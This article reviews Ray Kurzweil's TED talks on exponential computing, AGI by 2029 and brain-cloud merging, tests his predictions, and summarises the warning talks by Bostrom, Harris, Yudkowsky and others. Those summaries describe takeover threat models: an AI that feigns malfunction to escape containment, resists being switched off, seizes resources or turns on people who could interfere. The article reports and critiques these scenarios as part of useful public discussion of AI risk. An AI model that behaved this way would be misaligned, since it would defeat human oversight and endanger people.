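# Ray Kurzweil's TED talks on the singularity and hybrid thinking

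## Kurzweil's TED talks and how far they reached

Ray Kurzweil is an American inventor and futurist who spoke at the TED conference in 2005, 2009, 2014 and 2024. Across the four talks, he argued that computing power grows exponentially, that machines will match human intelligence around 2029, and that people will merge with them. From 2015 on, other TED speakers agreed that superhuman AI was coming and warned that it could end in catastrophe.

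TED stands for Technology, Entertainment, Design. Its live audience is small, wealthy and influential. In 2009 Peter Pae's *Los Angeles Times* article *Scientists and Google create Singularity University to solve big problems* called TED an "invitation-only confab" and named Bill Gates, Jane Goodall and Bono among the attendees. The online audience is far larger because TED has posted talks free since 2006. The description of Kurzweil's *Get ready for hybrid thinking* gives TED's limit as 18 minutes, although TheTVDB lists his first talk, *The accelerating power of technology*, at 24 minutes. Talks of this length have room for a thesis, some graphs and a forecast, but little time for objections.

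Kurzweil came to forecasting from engineering. At a Council on Foreign Relations event in November 2005, published as *An Exponentially Expanding Future From Exponentially Shrinking Technology*, the host credited him with the first machine that read print aloud to blind people, the first software that recognised printed characters in any font, and the first music synthesizer that could recreate a grand piano. President Clinton gave him the National Medal of Technology in 1999, and the National Inventors Hall of Fame admitted him in 2002, as Dartmouth's *‘True Genius’ Ray Kurzweil Discusses the Future of Higher Education* (2012) also records. Kurzweil told the Council that he began tracking technology trends because an invention takes two or three years to finish and has to make sense in the world that exists by then. By 2005 he had a team of ten gathering the data.

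Kurzweil's books include *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), *How to Create a Mind* and *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024). TED's biography accompanying his talk *A university for the coming singularity* (Kurzweil, 2009) lists him as Director of Engineering at Google, heading a team that works on machine intelligence and language comprehension.

### AGI, superintelligence and the singularity

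Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across nearly all intellectual tasks. In *What happens when our computers get smarter than we are?*, the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom (2015) described much the same thing in more practical terms, as a machine that can do almost any job as well as an adult human. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds people across the same intellectual tasks.

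The singularity is a hypothesised point at which AI drives change faster than people can follow. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, popularised the idea in a 1993 essay. In Vinge's account, as retold in *Welcome to the singularity* (Kahn, 2026), people build something more intelligent than themselves, which speeds up progress, including progress in building still more intelligent things. This continues to "the point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules."

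Kurzweil kept the runaway process, but in his version people merge with the machines through nanotechnology and brain-computer links, and so share in the growth. *The Singularity Is Near* predicted this for 2045. Kurzweil repeated the date years later on Lex Fridman's podcast, in *Singularity, Superintelligence, and Immortality*, and again at TED in 2024.

The two versions are easy to confuse, and TED confuses them on its page for Kurzweil (2024), *The last 6 decades of AI*, which defines the singularity as "the point at which human intelligence merges with machine intelligence". A reader who saw only this definition would mistake Kurzweil's addition for the whole idea, and would not learn that a singularity could leave people out.

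### The talks and their view counts

Kurzweil's first talk, *The accelerating power of technology* (2005), made the case for exponential growth. The 2009 talk restated that case in eight minutes and launched a school. *Get ready for hybrid thinking* (2014) proposed that people would do part of their thinking on computers linked to their brains, and the 2024 talk looked back on his six decades in the field.

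Four speakers gave the warning talks, which argue that superhuman AI could escape human control or cause extinction. Bostrom gave the first. Sam Harris, a neuroscientist and philosopher with a popular podcast, gave *Can we build AI without losing control over it?* in 2016. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who gave *Will Superintelligent AI End the World?*, has worked since 2001 on what people now call alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue what its makers or users intend. The most recent talk is *The Catastrophic Risks of AI* (2025), by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio.

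TED appears to keep a single view count for each talk across all its language editions. The English page for Kurzweil's first talk showed 3,038,440 views on 24 April 2024, and its Japanese page showed 101 more a day later. The table gives the latest dated count for each talk, with a dash where there is none.

| Speaker | Event | Title | Views | Date of count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | TED2005 | The accelerating power of technology | 3,038,541 | 25 April 2024 |
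| Kurzweil | TED2009 | A university for the coming singularity | 1,025,725 | January 2020 or earlier |
| Kurzweil | TED2014 | Get ready for hybrid thinking | 3,830,565 | 19 April 2024 |
| Kurzweil | TED2024 | The last 6 decades of AI — and what comes next | 800,199 | 27 November 2024 |
| Bostrom | TED2015 | What happens when our computers get smarter than we are? | 4,632,705 | January 2020 or earlier |
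| Harris | TEDSummit 2016 | Can we build AI without losing control over it? | 6,197,515 | 10 May 2024 |
| Yudkowsky | TED2023 | Will superintelligent AI end the world? | – | – |
| Bengio | TED2025 | The catastrophic risks of AI — and a safer path | – | – |

The dates in the last column are years apart, so the rows can't be compared directly. A website that copied TED's data until January 2020 allows a fairer comparison. There, Kurzweil's 2005 talk had 2,876,494 views and his 2014 talk had 3,548,296. Including his 2009 talk, the total was about 7.5 million. Bostrom and Harris together had about 9.7 million views from two talks, both online for less time than Kurzweil's.

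The gap had widened by spring 2024. Kurzweil's 2005 talk had gained about 6% on its earlier figure and his 2014 talk about 8%, while Harris's had gained 23%. These rates are rough because the site may have copied the figures for different talks on different days, but that is unlikely to explain such a large difference unless Harris's earlier figure was already very out of date.

Kurzweil's view counts were good for TED but not exceptional. *How technology evolves*, which the technology writer Kevin Kelly (2005) gave at the same event, had 2,368,681 views in July 2024, about 670,000 fewer than Kurzweil's talk. YouTube lists 2.7 million views for Bostrom's talk and 3.7 million for Harris's, but these counts are undated. It is unclear whether TED's totals already include the YouTube views, so the two should not be added together.

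### How TED carried the message

TED invited Kurzweil to speak four times in nineteen years, which gave him a standing that a single popular video would not have. TED's descriptions of him and his talks also helped. TED writes on its page for the 2005 talk that Kurzweil explains "in abundant, grounded detail" why, by the 2020s, "nanobots will be operating your consciousness", which presents the forecast as a fact. (A nanobot is a hypothetical robot about the size of a blood cell or smaller.) TED's speaker biography calls his writing "dizzying -- yet convincing". The later talk descriptions are more careful, saying that Kurzweil "suggests" in 2014 and explains "his prediction" in 2024.

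Praise of this kind is weak evidence that TED took Kurzweil's side, because these blurbs are meant to promote the speaker and the other camp got similar treatment. The description of Harris's talk begins "Scared of superintelligent AI? You should be", though it goes on to attribute the view to Harris.

A Hong Kong university library lists *The Accelerating Power of Technology* as a teaching resource and reprints TED's sentence about grounded detail word for word. The Australian air force's learning site recommends the 2024 talk for military education at all levels and summarises it in five favourable points. TED reused the 2014 material within days in *26 ideas from the future* (2014), a collection of forecasts from speakers and attendees. It included Kurzweil's prediction that nanobots would link the brain to the cloud in the 2030s. A nearby entry gave a prediction from Nicholas Negroponte,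 founder of the MIT Media Lab, that people would learn English by swallowing a pill.

Kurzweil's example in that piece was seeing Chris Anderson, TED's curator, walking towards him and needing something clever to say. Anderson held a merger view himself. In *Not Machines Plural, Machine Singular*, Anderson (2015) granted that a superintelligence might wipe people out, but thought it more likely to draw on what they could contribute. "Us versus the machines is the wrong mental model," he wrote. Although Anderson was sympathetic to Kurzweil's conclusion, his conference also had Bostrom speak that year, and Bostrom argued that superintelligence was dangerous. Bostrom had already spoken at TEDGlobal in July 2005, five months after Kurzweil's debut, in *A philosophical quest for our biggest problems*.

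Yudkowsky, who warns about the dangers of AI, had a less smooth route to the TED audience. He told the audience that the organisers had invited him only the Friday before, and he spoke for six minutes without slides. A recording was first available behind the conference paywall, then appeared on a TEDx YouTube channel, probably by accident, and disappeared before the official release.

TED helped Kurzweil most concretely in February 2009, when he used its stage to announce Singularity University. His co-founder was Peter Diamandis, a promoter of private spaceflight. Pete Worden, director of NASA's Ames Research Center in Silicon Valley, was also behind the school, which would be based at Ames. Google was a sponsor. Kurzweil told the audience that Larry Page, Google's co-founder, had made "an impassioned speech" at the organising meeting, saying Google would back the school if it worked on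 major challenges facing humanity. The founders therefore gave the last third of the nine-week summer course to a group project on such a challenge.

Singularity University charged $25,000 in tuition, planned to take about 40 students in its first session and hoped for 120 the next summer, according to Scientific American's *Singularity University*. It never became a degree-granting university, and it later went by Singularity Group. StarTalk, the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson's show, used that later name when it introduced Kurzweil as a co-founder.

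### How much of the reach was TED's doing

Three or four million views are a poor measure of how much TED contributed to Kurzweil's fame, because nearly everyone who has watched his first talk did so after *The Singularity Is Near* was a bestseller. Kurzweil gave the talk in February 2005, to the people in the room, and the book came out that autumn. By 30 November it was in its fourth printing after two months and had been number one on Amazon in both science and philosophy. TheTVDB dates the talk's appearance on YouTube to 12 January 2007. The talk may have won the book some well-placed early readers in the hall, but the online audience cannot explain the book's initial success.

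Kurzweil also reached audiences through other channels before and after his TED talks. *The Age of Spiritual Machines* had already topped Amazon's science list and been translated into nine languages. Big Think's *Ray Kurzweil* credits a *Time* magazine cover story with bringing his theories to the general public. Even for Singularity University, the best case for TED's influence, Diamandis got the idea while reading one of Kurzweil's books. Kurzweil's prominence as a bestselling author surely also helped get him invited to TED, since the conference relies on well-known speakers.

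A view count also does not measure belief, since it includes converts, sceptics and students who found the video on a library list. The same person may well have watched both Kurzweil and Harris and added one to each total. To isolate TED's effect, one would have to know what viewers thought before and after watching, and compare them with people who had only read the book or the magazine.

TED can more safely take credit for keeping the argument easy to access. A free video with subtitles is easier to assign to a class or send to a colleague than a book of several hundred pages, and the 2005 talk was still getting roughly a hundred views a day in 2024.

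### The word in 2026

By 2026 talk of the singularity had spread well beyond futurists. Elon Musk said in January that "we have entered the singularity", and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed on a podcast in July. In August Patrick and John Collison, the founders of the payments company Stripe, wrote to investors that the world had entered it "as of January 1st". Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told the International Monetary Fund in October that it had begun that year. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was a little more cautious and placed humanity "in the foothills".

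Kahn, who collected these statements for *Fortune*, also reported what some of the speakers meant. Stripe's evidence was that incorporations through its Atlas service had more than doubled and that the median new customer in 2026 was earning 50% more than the median new customer in 2025 had at the same stage. Clark, who quoted Vinge, meant scientific progress so fast that people struggle to follow it. Kahn illustrated this with the 722 mathematical papers, addressing more than 370 open problems, that OpenAI released in October from a single unreleased model.

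None of that involves anyone merging with a computer. The singularity these executives announced is Vinge's, or a mild form of it, and it arrived nineteen years before the date Kurzweil had set for his own. Musk and Altman have also said that people will eventually have to merge with computers, but their reason is closer to the warning talks than to Kurzweil's. They see merging as the only hope of controlling superintelligent machines.

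## Kurzweil's argument and how its predictions have fared

Kurzweil bases his prediction that people will merge with machines on what he calls the law of accelerating returns. He argues that evolution and technology speed up because each stage's products are used to build the next.

### Why progress should be exponential

In his 2005 talk, Kurzweil traced the history of evolution and technology. DNA took billions of years to evolve, and later stages of evolution used it to store information. The Cambrian explosion, in which animal body plans evolved, took only about 10 million years. Humans evolved over hundreds of thousands of years, and early technology such as stone tools and fire took tens of thousands. Inventors then used existing technology to develop the next generation. For example, they designed the first computers with pen and paper and now use computers to design new ones.

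A quantity that doubles every T years grows exponentially, by a factor of 2^(t/T) in t years. Kurzweil measured computing by its price-performance, the amount of computation that a fixed, inflation-adjusted sum of money buys. He put the doubling time at three years in 1900, two years in mid-century and one year by 2005. So the law consists of two claims, that computing grows exponentially and that the doubling time gets shorter.

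Each technology runs into limits, but Kurzweil argued that the curve doesn't depend on any single one. It had already spanned electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. When engineers could not make vacuum tubes any smaller and still keep the vacuum, transistors replaced them. In 2009 Kurzweil expected Moore's law, the steady shrinking of transistors on flat chips, to end around 2020 and three-dimensional molecular circuits to come next.

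Some critics said Kurzweil had picked historical milestones to fit a straight line. In response, he plotted 15 lists that other people had compiled, including Carl Sagan's, and got the same line. He also granted that nobody can predict a particular invention, but compared the whole industry to a gas, since physicists can predict how a gas behaves overall without following any one molecule. He later told the Council on Foreign Relations that he had been projecting the curve forward since 1981 and that computing was still exactly on it 36 years later.

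Kurzweil thinks most people miss all this because their intuition is linear. Thirty steps of one get you to 30, while thirty doublings get you to about a billion. The Human Genome Project, his favourite example, had sequenced only 1% of the genome halfway through its schedule, and sceptics thought it was failing. But its output was doubling every year, and seven doublings take 1% to 128%, so the project finished on time.

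### From faster computers to hybrid thinking

Kurzweil estimated that $1,000 bought computing power between that of an insect's brain and a mouse's in 2005, and would buy as much as a human brain's in the 2020s. He planned to get the software from the brain itself. The resolution of brain scanning was doubling every year, and researchers had already simulated about 15 of the brain's several hundred regions. He said they would finish reverse-engineering the whole brain by 2029.

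In 2014 Kurzweil described how he thought the neocortex, the folded outer layer of the mammalian brain, produces human thinking. Stretched out, the neocortex is about the size and thickness of a table napkin. He said it consists of about 300 million modules, each of which can learn, remember and carry out a pattern. The modules form a hierarchy, which he illustrated with the word "Apple".

At the lowest level, some modules respond only to the crossbar of a capital A. When one of them detects a crossbar, it sends a high probability up to the next level, where another module may recognise the whole letter. A module at a higher level recognises the word. Once the word module has received A, P, P and L, it signals back down to the modules for E that an E is likely, and they lower their thresholds. They can then recognise a sloppy E that they would normally miss, and the word module registers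 "Apple".

Five levels further up, a module might combine a fabric, a voice and a perfume to recognise Kurzweil's wife. Modules for irony, humour and beauty are ten levels above that. Kurzweil thinks they are no more sophisticated than the ones below, because the complexity lies in the hierarchy underneath. As evidence for humour modules, he cites a 16-year-old girl who was awake during brain surgery and found everything hilarious whenever the surgeons stimulated certain points on her neocortex.

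If thinking works like this, more modules should mean more thought. About two million years ago, our ancestors developed large foreheads and gained more neocortex of much the same kind. Kurzweil credits this increase with language, art and science. He expects the next expansion to be in the cloud. Around 2034, nanobots would enter the brain through the capillaries and connect the neocortex to a synthetic one, allowing what he calls hybrid thinking.

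The brain's part of hybrid thinking stays the same size while the computers' part keeps growing. If the two started out equal and the computers' part doubled every year, the brain would be about a thousandth of the whole after ten years. Kurzweil predicted much greater growth in an October 2025 lecture, saying that human intelligence will expand a millionfold by 2045 (MIT News, *Ray Kurzweil ’70 reinforces his optimism in tech progress*).

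This is why he told the 2005 audience that the future is "not just an alien invasion of intelligent machines". People who merged with AI would share its powers and have no separate rival to fear. But the timing is a problem for this argument, because by Kurzweil's own dates machines match people in 2029 and the brain link arrives in the 2030s, so the machines would be here for some years without the merger.

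In 2024 Kurzweil still predicted that AGI would arrive in 2029, the date he first gave in 1999. He recalled that Stanford then held a conference where hundreds of AI scientists agreed AGI would come, but in about 100 years. By 2024 Elon Musk was predicting AGI in two years.

Kurzweil also told TED that people would soon reach "longevity escape velocity", the point at which medical progress adds at least a year of life for every year that passes. So far, he said, "you lose a year, you get back four months" (Jefferson Public Radio, *Could AI extend your life indefinitely?*, 2025). To reach twelve months by 2032, his current date, the rate would have to triple in eight years. He had earlier written in Fortune that the most diligent people would get there by around 2030. Scientists are intrigued but "far from convinced", according to Gefen's *‘By 2032, we will defeat aging’* (2026).

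### Checking the doubling rate

Kurzweil's 2024 talk includes enough figures to calculate an average growth rate. He said that a constant dollar bought 0.000007 calculations per second in 1939, and he gave a figure of half a trillion for 2024, from a new Nvidia chip. He didn't repeat "per dollar" for the second figure, but he must have meant it, since a whole chip of that kind is thousands of times faster than that.

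- Growth: 500,000,000,000 ÷ 0.000007 ≈ 7.1 × 10¹⁶
- Doublings: log₂(7.1 × 10¹⁶) ≈ 56
- Average doubling time: 85 years ÷ 56 ≈ 1.5 years

This growth is remarkable for continuing through a world war and several changes of technology. The average is slower than one doubling a year, but that alone doesn't refute Kurzweil. He said the early decades were slower, so recent data are a better test of his claim.

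Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, has estimated the price-performance of the AI chips sold in each quarter from 2023 to 2025. It divided the chips' combined peak performance by the inflation-adjusted amount buyers spent on them. Price-performance grew by 49% a year, doubling every 1.7 years, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.4 to 2.3 years. Kurzweil's yearly doubling is outside that range. Growth was uneven, at 6% a year until mid-2024 and then roughly 100% a year as Nvidia's Blackwell chips took over, so Kurzweil's rate could look exactly right or far too high if measured over a short period.

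A longer comparison gives almost the same result as the full three years. Nvidia's GB300, which went on sale in 2025, is about 37 times as cost-effective as its P100 of 2016. That is 5.2 doublings in nine years, or one every 1.7 years. Doubling every year would have made it 512 times as cost-effective.

Computing still gets exponentially cheaper, as the first half of the law predicts, but contrary to the second half, the doubling time has stopped shrinking and is now slightly longer than the average since 1939. In 2005 Kurzweil expected 25 doublings by 2029, a gain of about 33 million times, but at Epoch AI's rate, 24 years would bring about 14 doublings, a gain of roughly 18,000 times. Molecular circuits also haven't replaced silicon, which today's AI chips still use.

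Kurzweil's predictions fare better if we count improvements in software. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found in *The Price of Progress* that the price of reaching a given score on AI benchmarks has fallen five to ten times a year, halving every four or five months. But much of AI's recent growth has come from spending more money. The computation used to train the leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI (2026). Getting more computation per dollar explains a factor of about 1.5 a year. Most of the remaining factor of more than three must come from developers buying more chips and running them for longer.

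### The dated predictions

The table shows how the main predictions from the four talks had fared as of December 2026. Where Kurzweil gave a number of years, the due date is that many years after the talk.

| Prediction | Talk | Due | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computers disappear into clothing and surroundings | 2005 | 2010 | Missed |
| Images written to the retina give full-immersion virtual reality | 2005 | 2010 | Missed |
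| Phones routinely translate between languages | 2005 | No date | Met |
| Robotic blood cells | 2005 | About 2020 | Missed |
| Solar power meets all energy needs | 2009 | 2025 | Missed |
| Search engines read for understanding | 2014 | 2019–2024 | Met |
| Human brain fully reverse-engineered | 2005 | 2029 | Not yet due |
| AGI | 2024 | 2029 | Not yet due |
| Longevity escape velocity | 2024 | Early 2030s | Not yet due |
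| Nanobots link the brain to the cloud | 2014 | About 2034 | Not yet due |

Both successes are in software. The search prediction is more impressive, because in 2014 search engines mostly matched words and links, and by 2024 the big ones were using language models to read pages and write answers. A stricter judge could call it a partial success, since these systems still make mistakes and people disagree about whether they understand anything.

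The four misses all needed new physical devices, or far more of existing ones. For solar power, Kurzweil counted eight doublings of two years each, a factor of 256, which implies that it met about 0.4% of the world's energy needs in 2009. Solar power has grown very fast since, but its share in 2025 was still below 10%. The devices the size of blood cells are further off. In 2005 Kurzweil described one that had cured type 1 diabetes in rats. Twenty years later he told Jefferson Public Radio's listeners about his own artificial pancreas, which is a real advance but is worn outside his body. It measures his glucose and works out how much insulin he needs.

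In 2005, Kurzweil's scenario for 2029 included nanobots in the brain, but by 2014 he had moved the date to 2034. In September 2026 he became an adviser to Subsense, a startup working on a brain-computer interface that, unlike Elon Musk's Neuralink, would not require surgery. Users would snort nanoparticles, according to *AI visionary Ray Kurzweil is joining a Silicon Valley startup* (Oreskovic, 2026). Even if this works, it would fall far short of the robots Kurzweil predicted, which would connect the neocortex to a synthetic copy in the cloud.

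Kurzweil's prediction of AGI by 2029 has held up best. AI is now solving hundreds of open problems in mathematics, and some of its developers say the singularity has begun. If anything, his date now looks cautious, although the scientists at Stanford thought it was about 70 years too early.

### Did AI come from the brain?

If AGI does arrive by 2029, it won't be by the route Kurzweil described. He expected the software to come from scanning the brain and copying how it works. Today's leading systems are neural networks that developers train on huge amounts of text and other data, without brain scans. Training adjusts billions of numbers inside the network until it gets good at predicting what comes next.

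Brain modelling was behind schedule early on, by Kurzweil's own count. He told TED in 2005 that researchers had modelled about 15 regions, and in 2009 he said about 20. Brain data may have been doubling every year, but the number of modelled regions had grown by only a third in four years. If it kept growing at that rate, it would not reach several hundred until the 2040s or so. Understanding grew more slowly than data, although Kurzweil's argument required them to grow at the same rate.

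Kurzweil still deserves some credit. Neural networks are loosely based on the brain, and many of them build up from simple features to abstract ones, as his modules do. His "Apple" example, in which the first four letters create an expectation of the fifth, resembles how a language model predicts the next piece of text. In 1999 he also predicted that "massively parallel neural nets" would be in wide use by 2019, which was far from obvious at the time. But he listed them alongside genetic algorithms, which breed programs by trial and error. In 2014 he compared his own method to hierarchical hidden Markov models, an older statistical technique that language models no longer use.

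By 2024 Kurzweil was explaining language models by the growth of computing power alone, and his argument has relied almost entirely on that growth. AGI in 2029 would strongly support his extrapolation of the computing curve, but it would be little evidence that the neocortex works as he says, and even less that anyone can connect it to a computer.

### Armstrong's audits

Ten predictions are too few to judge a forecaster by. Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, used a much larger set in *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013). He split the predictions for 2009 in Kurzweil's 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* into 172 statements and asked for volunteers online to rate them on a five-point scale from true to false. Eighteen people volunteered and nine did the ratings, each with the statements in a different random order.

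The first group of volunteers rated 42% of the predictions true or weakly true and 46% false or weakly false, and could not decide on the rest. A second group, from a site called Youtopia, rated 30% true and 57% false. Kurzweil had given himself 102 out of 108 in one count and 127 out of 147 in another. Armstrong called him "an acceptable prognosticator, with very poor self-assessment".

The 42% score is hard to judge because nobody has a score for an ordinary well-informed person making the same number of guesses in 1999. Some of the predictions were easy, such as the prediction that local roads would still be mostly conventional. Many also depend on the same assumptions, so one wrong idea about hardware can count as several misses.

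In 2020 Armstrong repeated the exercise with 34 volunteers and 105 of the book's predictions for 2019. Kurzweil did considerably worse, and about half of the ratings were a flat "false". The volunteers were unanimous on only five statements, all of which they rated false and all about virtual reality or virtual presence. One reader of the first audit had noticed that Kurzweil did much better on software than on hardware and biology, a split that also appears in the TED talks.

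Kurzweil's defenders can say that he is often right but early, and phone translation and neural networks support this. The defence is weak for Kurzweil in particular because he took up forecasting to time his inventions well, and his curves are supposed to get the timing right.

### Would the merged person still be you?

The philosopher Susan Schneider argues that even if the nanobots arrive, people who use them to merge with AI might not survive the merger. Her book *Artificial You* (2019) opens in 2045, the year of Kurzweil's singularity, in a shop called the Center for Mind Design. It sells brain upgrades such as "Human Calculator" for mathematics and "Hive Mind" for experiencing the thoughts of loved ones. In a post about the book, the Library of Congress (2025) asks at what point the upgrades would make the customer someone else.

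In an extract in Nautilus, Schneider describes two dangers. One is that microchips may be unable to support consciousness. If so, replacing the parts of the brain responsible for consciousness with chips would leave something that behaves like you but feels nothing. The other is that the result is conscious but a different person.

Kurzweil answers the second by saying that a person is a pattern. He compares himself to the pattern water makes as it rushes past rocks in a stream, which stays the same while the water changes. Philosophers call this view patternism, and Schneider tests it with Robert Sawyer's novel *Mindscan*. In the novel, Jake Sullivan, who has an inoperable brain tumour, pays a company to copy his mind into an android. After the scan he is still ill and lying in the machine, while the android goes off to live his life. Patternism implies that both are Jake, because they have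 the same pattern. But they are two people, so having the same pattern cannot be enough to make them the same person.

One could repair patternism by adding that a person must also follow a continuous path through space and time. Then the man in the scanner is Jake and the android is a replacement. But this means people couldn't survive by uploading themselves. It also counts against Kurzweil's hope, in Fortune, that people will eventually be able to back themselves up like digital files.

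The argument has less force against nanobots, which would leave the brain in place and make no second copy. A person who merged gradually would have one continuous history. But patternism itself still poses a problem for Kurzweil. If you are your pattern, you survive only if the pattern persists, and it isn't clear that it would in a mind a million times larger than your original one. He could reply that adults have very different minds from the children they once were. Schneider says only that after "too many changes" the person left may not be you, and it is hard to say how many changes that would take.

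Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (2026) presented Kurzweil's and Schneider's views side by side in November. Kurzweil said that people had already put language and purpose into machines, and that this "did not come from Mars", much as he had dismissed the idea of an alien invasion 21 years earlier. "We expand how we think," he said. "That's the definition of humans." This doesn't answer Schneider's question about whether each person who merges with machines would survive, because humanity could go on expanding even if none of them did.

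## The TED speakers who warned about superhuman AI

Schneider doubts that people would survive merging with AI. Nick Bostrom, Sam Harris and Eliezer Yudkowsky expect superhuman machines with goals of their own to come before people can merge with them, so they doubt a merger will happen.

### Bostrom on badly chosen goals

In 2015 Bostrom argued that small differences in intelligence can lead to huge differences in power. He compared Kanzi, an ape who had learned about 200 symbols, with the physicist Ed Witten. Their brains are much alike, and only 250,000 generations separate them from a common ancestor, but humans have nuclear missiles while apes use sticks. Chimpanzees are stronger than people, yet their fate depends mostly on what people do, and our fate could depend on a superintelligence in the same way.

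The superintelligence's goals would then matter a great deal. Bostrom asked his audience to think of intelligence as optimisation, a process that steers the world towards a goal, and to forget about evil robots. Such a process can be very effective whatever its goal is, so a highly intelligent machine need not have goals that people would find worthwhile.

Bostrom imagined an AI whose goal is to make people smile. While the AI is weak, it does useful or amusing things. Once it is superintelligent, it finds a more reliable method and takes over the world to put electrodes in people's faces. An AI told to solve a hard mathematical problem might turn the planet into a computer, and it would have a reason to act against people first, since they could interfere. Bostrom called these "cartoon examples". His general point was that a powerful optimiser will sacrifice anything its goal leaves out,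 as King Midas found when his food and his daughter turned to gold.

Bostrom doubted that we could switch off a superhuman AI. We may come to depend on it, as we do on the internet, which has no off switch. Chimpanzees had good reasons to stop humanity but never managed it, because people anticipate threats and plan around them, and an AI could do the same. He also doubted that a sealed computer would contain it. Hackers already get past such barriers by fooling employees, and an AI could pretend to malfunction so that its programmers would open it up.

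Bostrom proposed building an AI that would be safe even if it escaped, because it shared our values. Since nobody could write out everything people care about in computer code, the AI would use its intelligence to learn what we value, and its builders would give it the motivation to act on those values, including in situations they had never tested. He was fairly optimistic that this was possible, but he worried that someone might work out how to build a superintelligence before anyone had worked out how to make it safe.

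The learning half of this remedy has gone well. Today's language models learn a lot about human values from the text they train on, and any of them can explain what is wrong with the electrodes. But an AI can learn what people want without being motivated to pursue it, and developers still have no reliable way to give it that motivation.

### Harris on steady progress

Harris argued for superhuman machines from weaker assumptions than Kurzweil did. He assumed that intelligence is information processing in a physical system, that people will keep improving their machines, and that human intelligence is nowhere near the maximum. If so, machines will eventually surpass us. Harris said explicitly that this doesn't require Moore's law or exponential progress. The slower doubling rate that Epoch AI measured is a problem for Kurzweil's argument, but it would only delay the outcome Harris predicted.

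He defended the second assumption by asking what could stop progress for good. He suggested disasters such as nuclear war, a pandemic or an asteroid, and argued that any of them would have to be the worst event in human history to do so. This leaves out the possibility that governments ban the most dangerous AI research and leave the rest of technology alone.

Harris didn't expect the machines to hate us. He said people don't hate ants, but we kill them without a second thought when we want to put up a building where they live. He concluded that even the slightest difference between a superintelligence's goals and ours could destroy us. The ant comparison doesn't support that conclusion, because people and ants have almost no goals in common. A machine that shared most of our values might treat us much better than we treat ants.

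To show how far ahead a machine could get, Harris imagined an AI no smarter than a team of researchers at Stanford or MIT. Since electronic circuits run about a million times faster than biochemical ones, he said, it would do 20,000 years of human-level work in a week. The arithmetic is right:

- Work done in one week: 1,000,000 weeks
- In years: 1,000,000 ÷ 52.2 ≈ 19,200

The assumption behind it, that a machine would think a million times faster than a person, is shakier. A million is a fair figure for how much faster transistors are than neurons. Bostrom said that a neuron fires about 200 times a second and a transistor switches billions of times, which makes the transistor at least five million times faster. But the speed of a thought also depends on how many steps it takes. Language models run on these chips but write perhaps a hundred times faster than a person types.

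A million copies working at human speed could also do about 20,000 years of work in a week, and companies already run large teams of AI agents. However, copies can't split up steps that must happen in order, and thinking faster doesn't shorten a drug trial. For the same reasons, Harris's claim that a six-month lead in this race would be worth 500,000 years is too strong.

Much of Harris's talk was about why none of this frightens people. He said the audience would not have thought "Interesting" if he had persuaded them that their grandchildren would starve, but that death by science fiction is fun. He admitted that he couldn't summon the right emotion himself. He also had little patience with AI researchers who said that superintelligence was 50 or 100 years away, since nobody knew how long making it safe would take. Borrowing an analogy from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, he said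 that if aliens sent word that they would arrive in 50 years, we would not spend those years relaxing.

Harris worried about even a perfectly obedient superintelligence. A few trillionaires might own it while everyone else went hungry, and rival countries might start a war over a rumour that one existed. He had no solution, but called for something like a Manhattan Project to work out how to avoid an arms race and align AI with human interests.

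### Yudkowsky on the first failure

Chris Anderson put Yudkowsky on stage in 2023 after OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman and cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, according to MediaPost's *TED's Chris Anderson*. Brockman had demonstrated ChatGPT, and Marcus had called for an international body to regulate AI.

Bostrom's examples begin with someone choosing a bad goal, but Yudkowsky argued that developers can't reliably give an AI any goal. He said they adjust "giant, inscrutable matrices" of numbers until the system performs better, and nobody understands why it works. In his view, rewarding answers that people approve of produces a system that gets approval, but he did not expect that system to keep wanting nice things once it was smarter than the people rating its answers.

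He thought the problem could be solved with unlimited time and retries. Scientists usually learn from their mistakes, but a method that works on weak systems may fail for the first time on a system that can kill everyone, leaving nobody to fix it. He compared a conflict with such a system to a game against Stockfish, a leading chess program, where you can predict that you will lose but not which moves it will make.

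The comparison explains why Yudkowsky didn't describe in detail how AI would kill us, but it assumes that AI would be our opponent. Anderson asked him why AIs would want to harm us when they have no envy or anger. Yudkowsky replied that training could leave an AI with strange desires, and that almost any of them would lead it to harm us. If even one can never be satisfied, the AI will always have a use for more material and energy. It might kill us as a side effect of getting them, or to stop us from building a rival superintelligence.

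This is a good answer for an AI with an unlimited desire. An AI that wanted something finite, and stopped once it had it, would have much less use for the whole planet. How often training produces unlimited desires is an empirical question, and Yudkowsky offered no evidence on it in his six-minute talk.

Yudkowsky proposed an international ban on large training runs. Governments would track every sale of AI chips and monitor every data centre. They would also have to be willing to risk a shooting war to destroy an unmonitored data centre in a country that hadn't signed. He didn't expect any of this to happen. When Anderson asked whether he thought anything was justified, Yudkowsky said that he had not proposed violence by individuals and that such violence wouldn't work.

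Yudkowsky defended the military part by saying that all international agreements ultimately rest on force. That is an exaggeration, since many trade agreements last because each side wants the other to keep its word. But if he is right about the danger, a single country that cheated could kill everyone, and the threat of losing trade might not be enough to stop it.

### Other talks, and a merger talk in 2026

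Russell gave his own TED talk in 2017. He proposed machines that are unsure what people want and learn it by watching them. Such a machine would let you switch it off, because your reaching for the switch would be evidence that it was doing something wrong. In 2018 the MIT physicist Max Tegmark said that people had learned to handle fire and cars by making mistakes, but that this was a terrible way to learn with nuclear weapons or AGI.

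Yoshua Bengio's 2025 talk was about AI agents, systems that act on their own. He proposed "Scientist AI", which would try to understand the world without acting in it and could block dangerous actions by other systems. At the same conference, Tristan Harris, a technology ethicist, called the current AI race "insane". InspiringApps' *Top AI TED Talks From the 2025 Conference* recounts his argument that people have escaped seemingly inevitable arms races before, including the one in nuclear testing.

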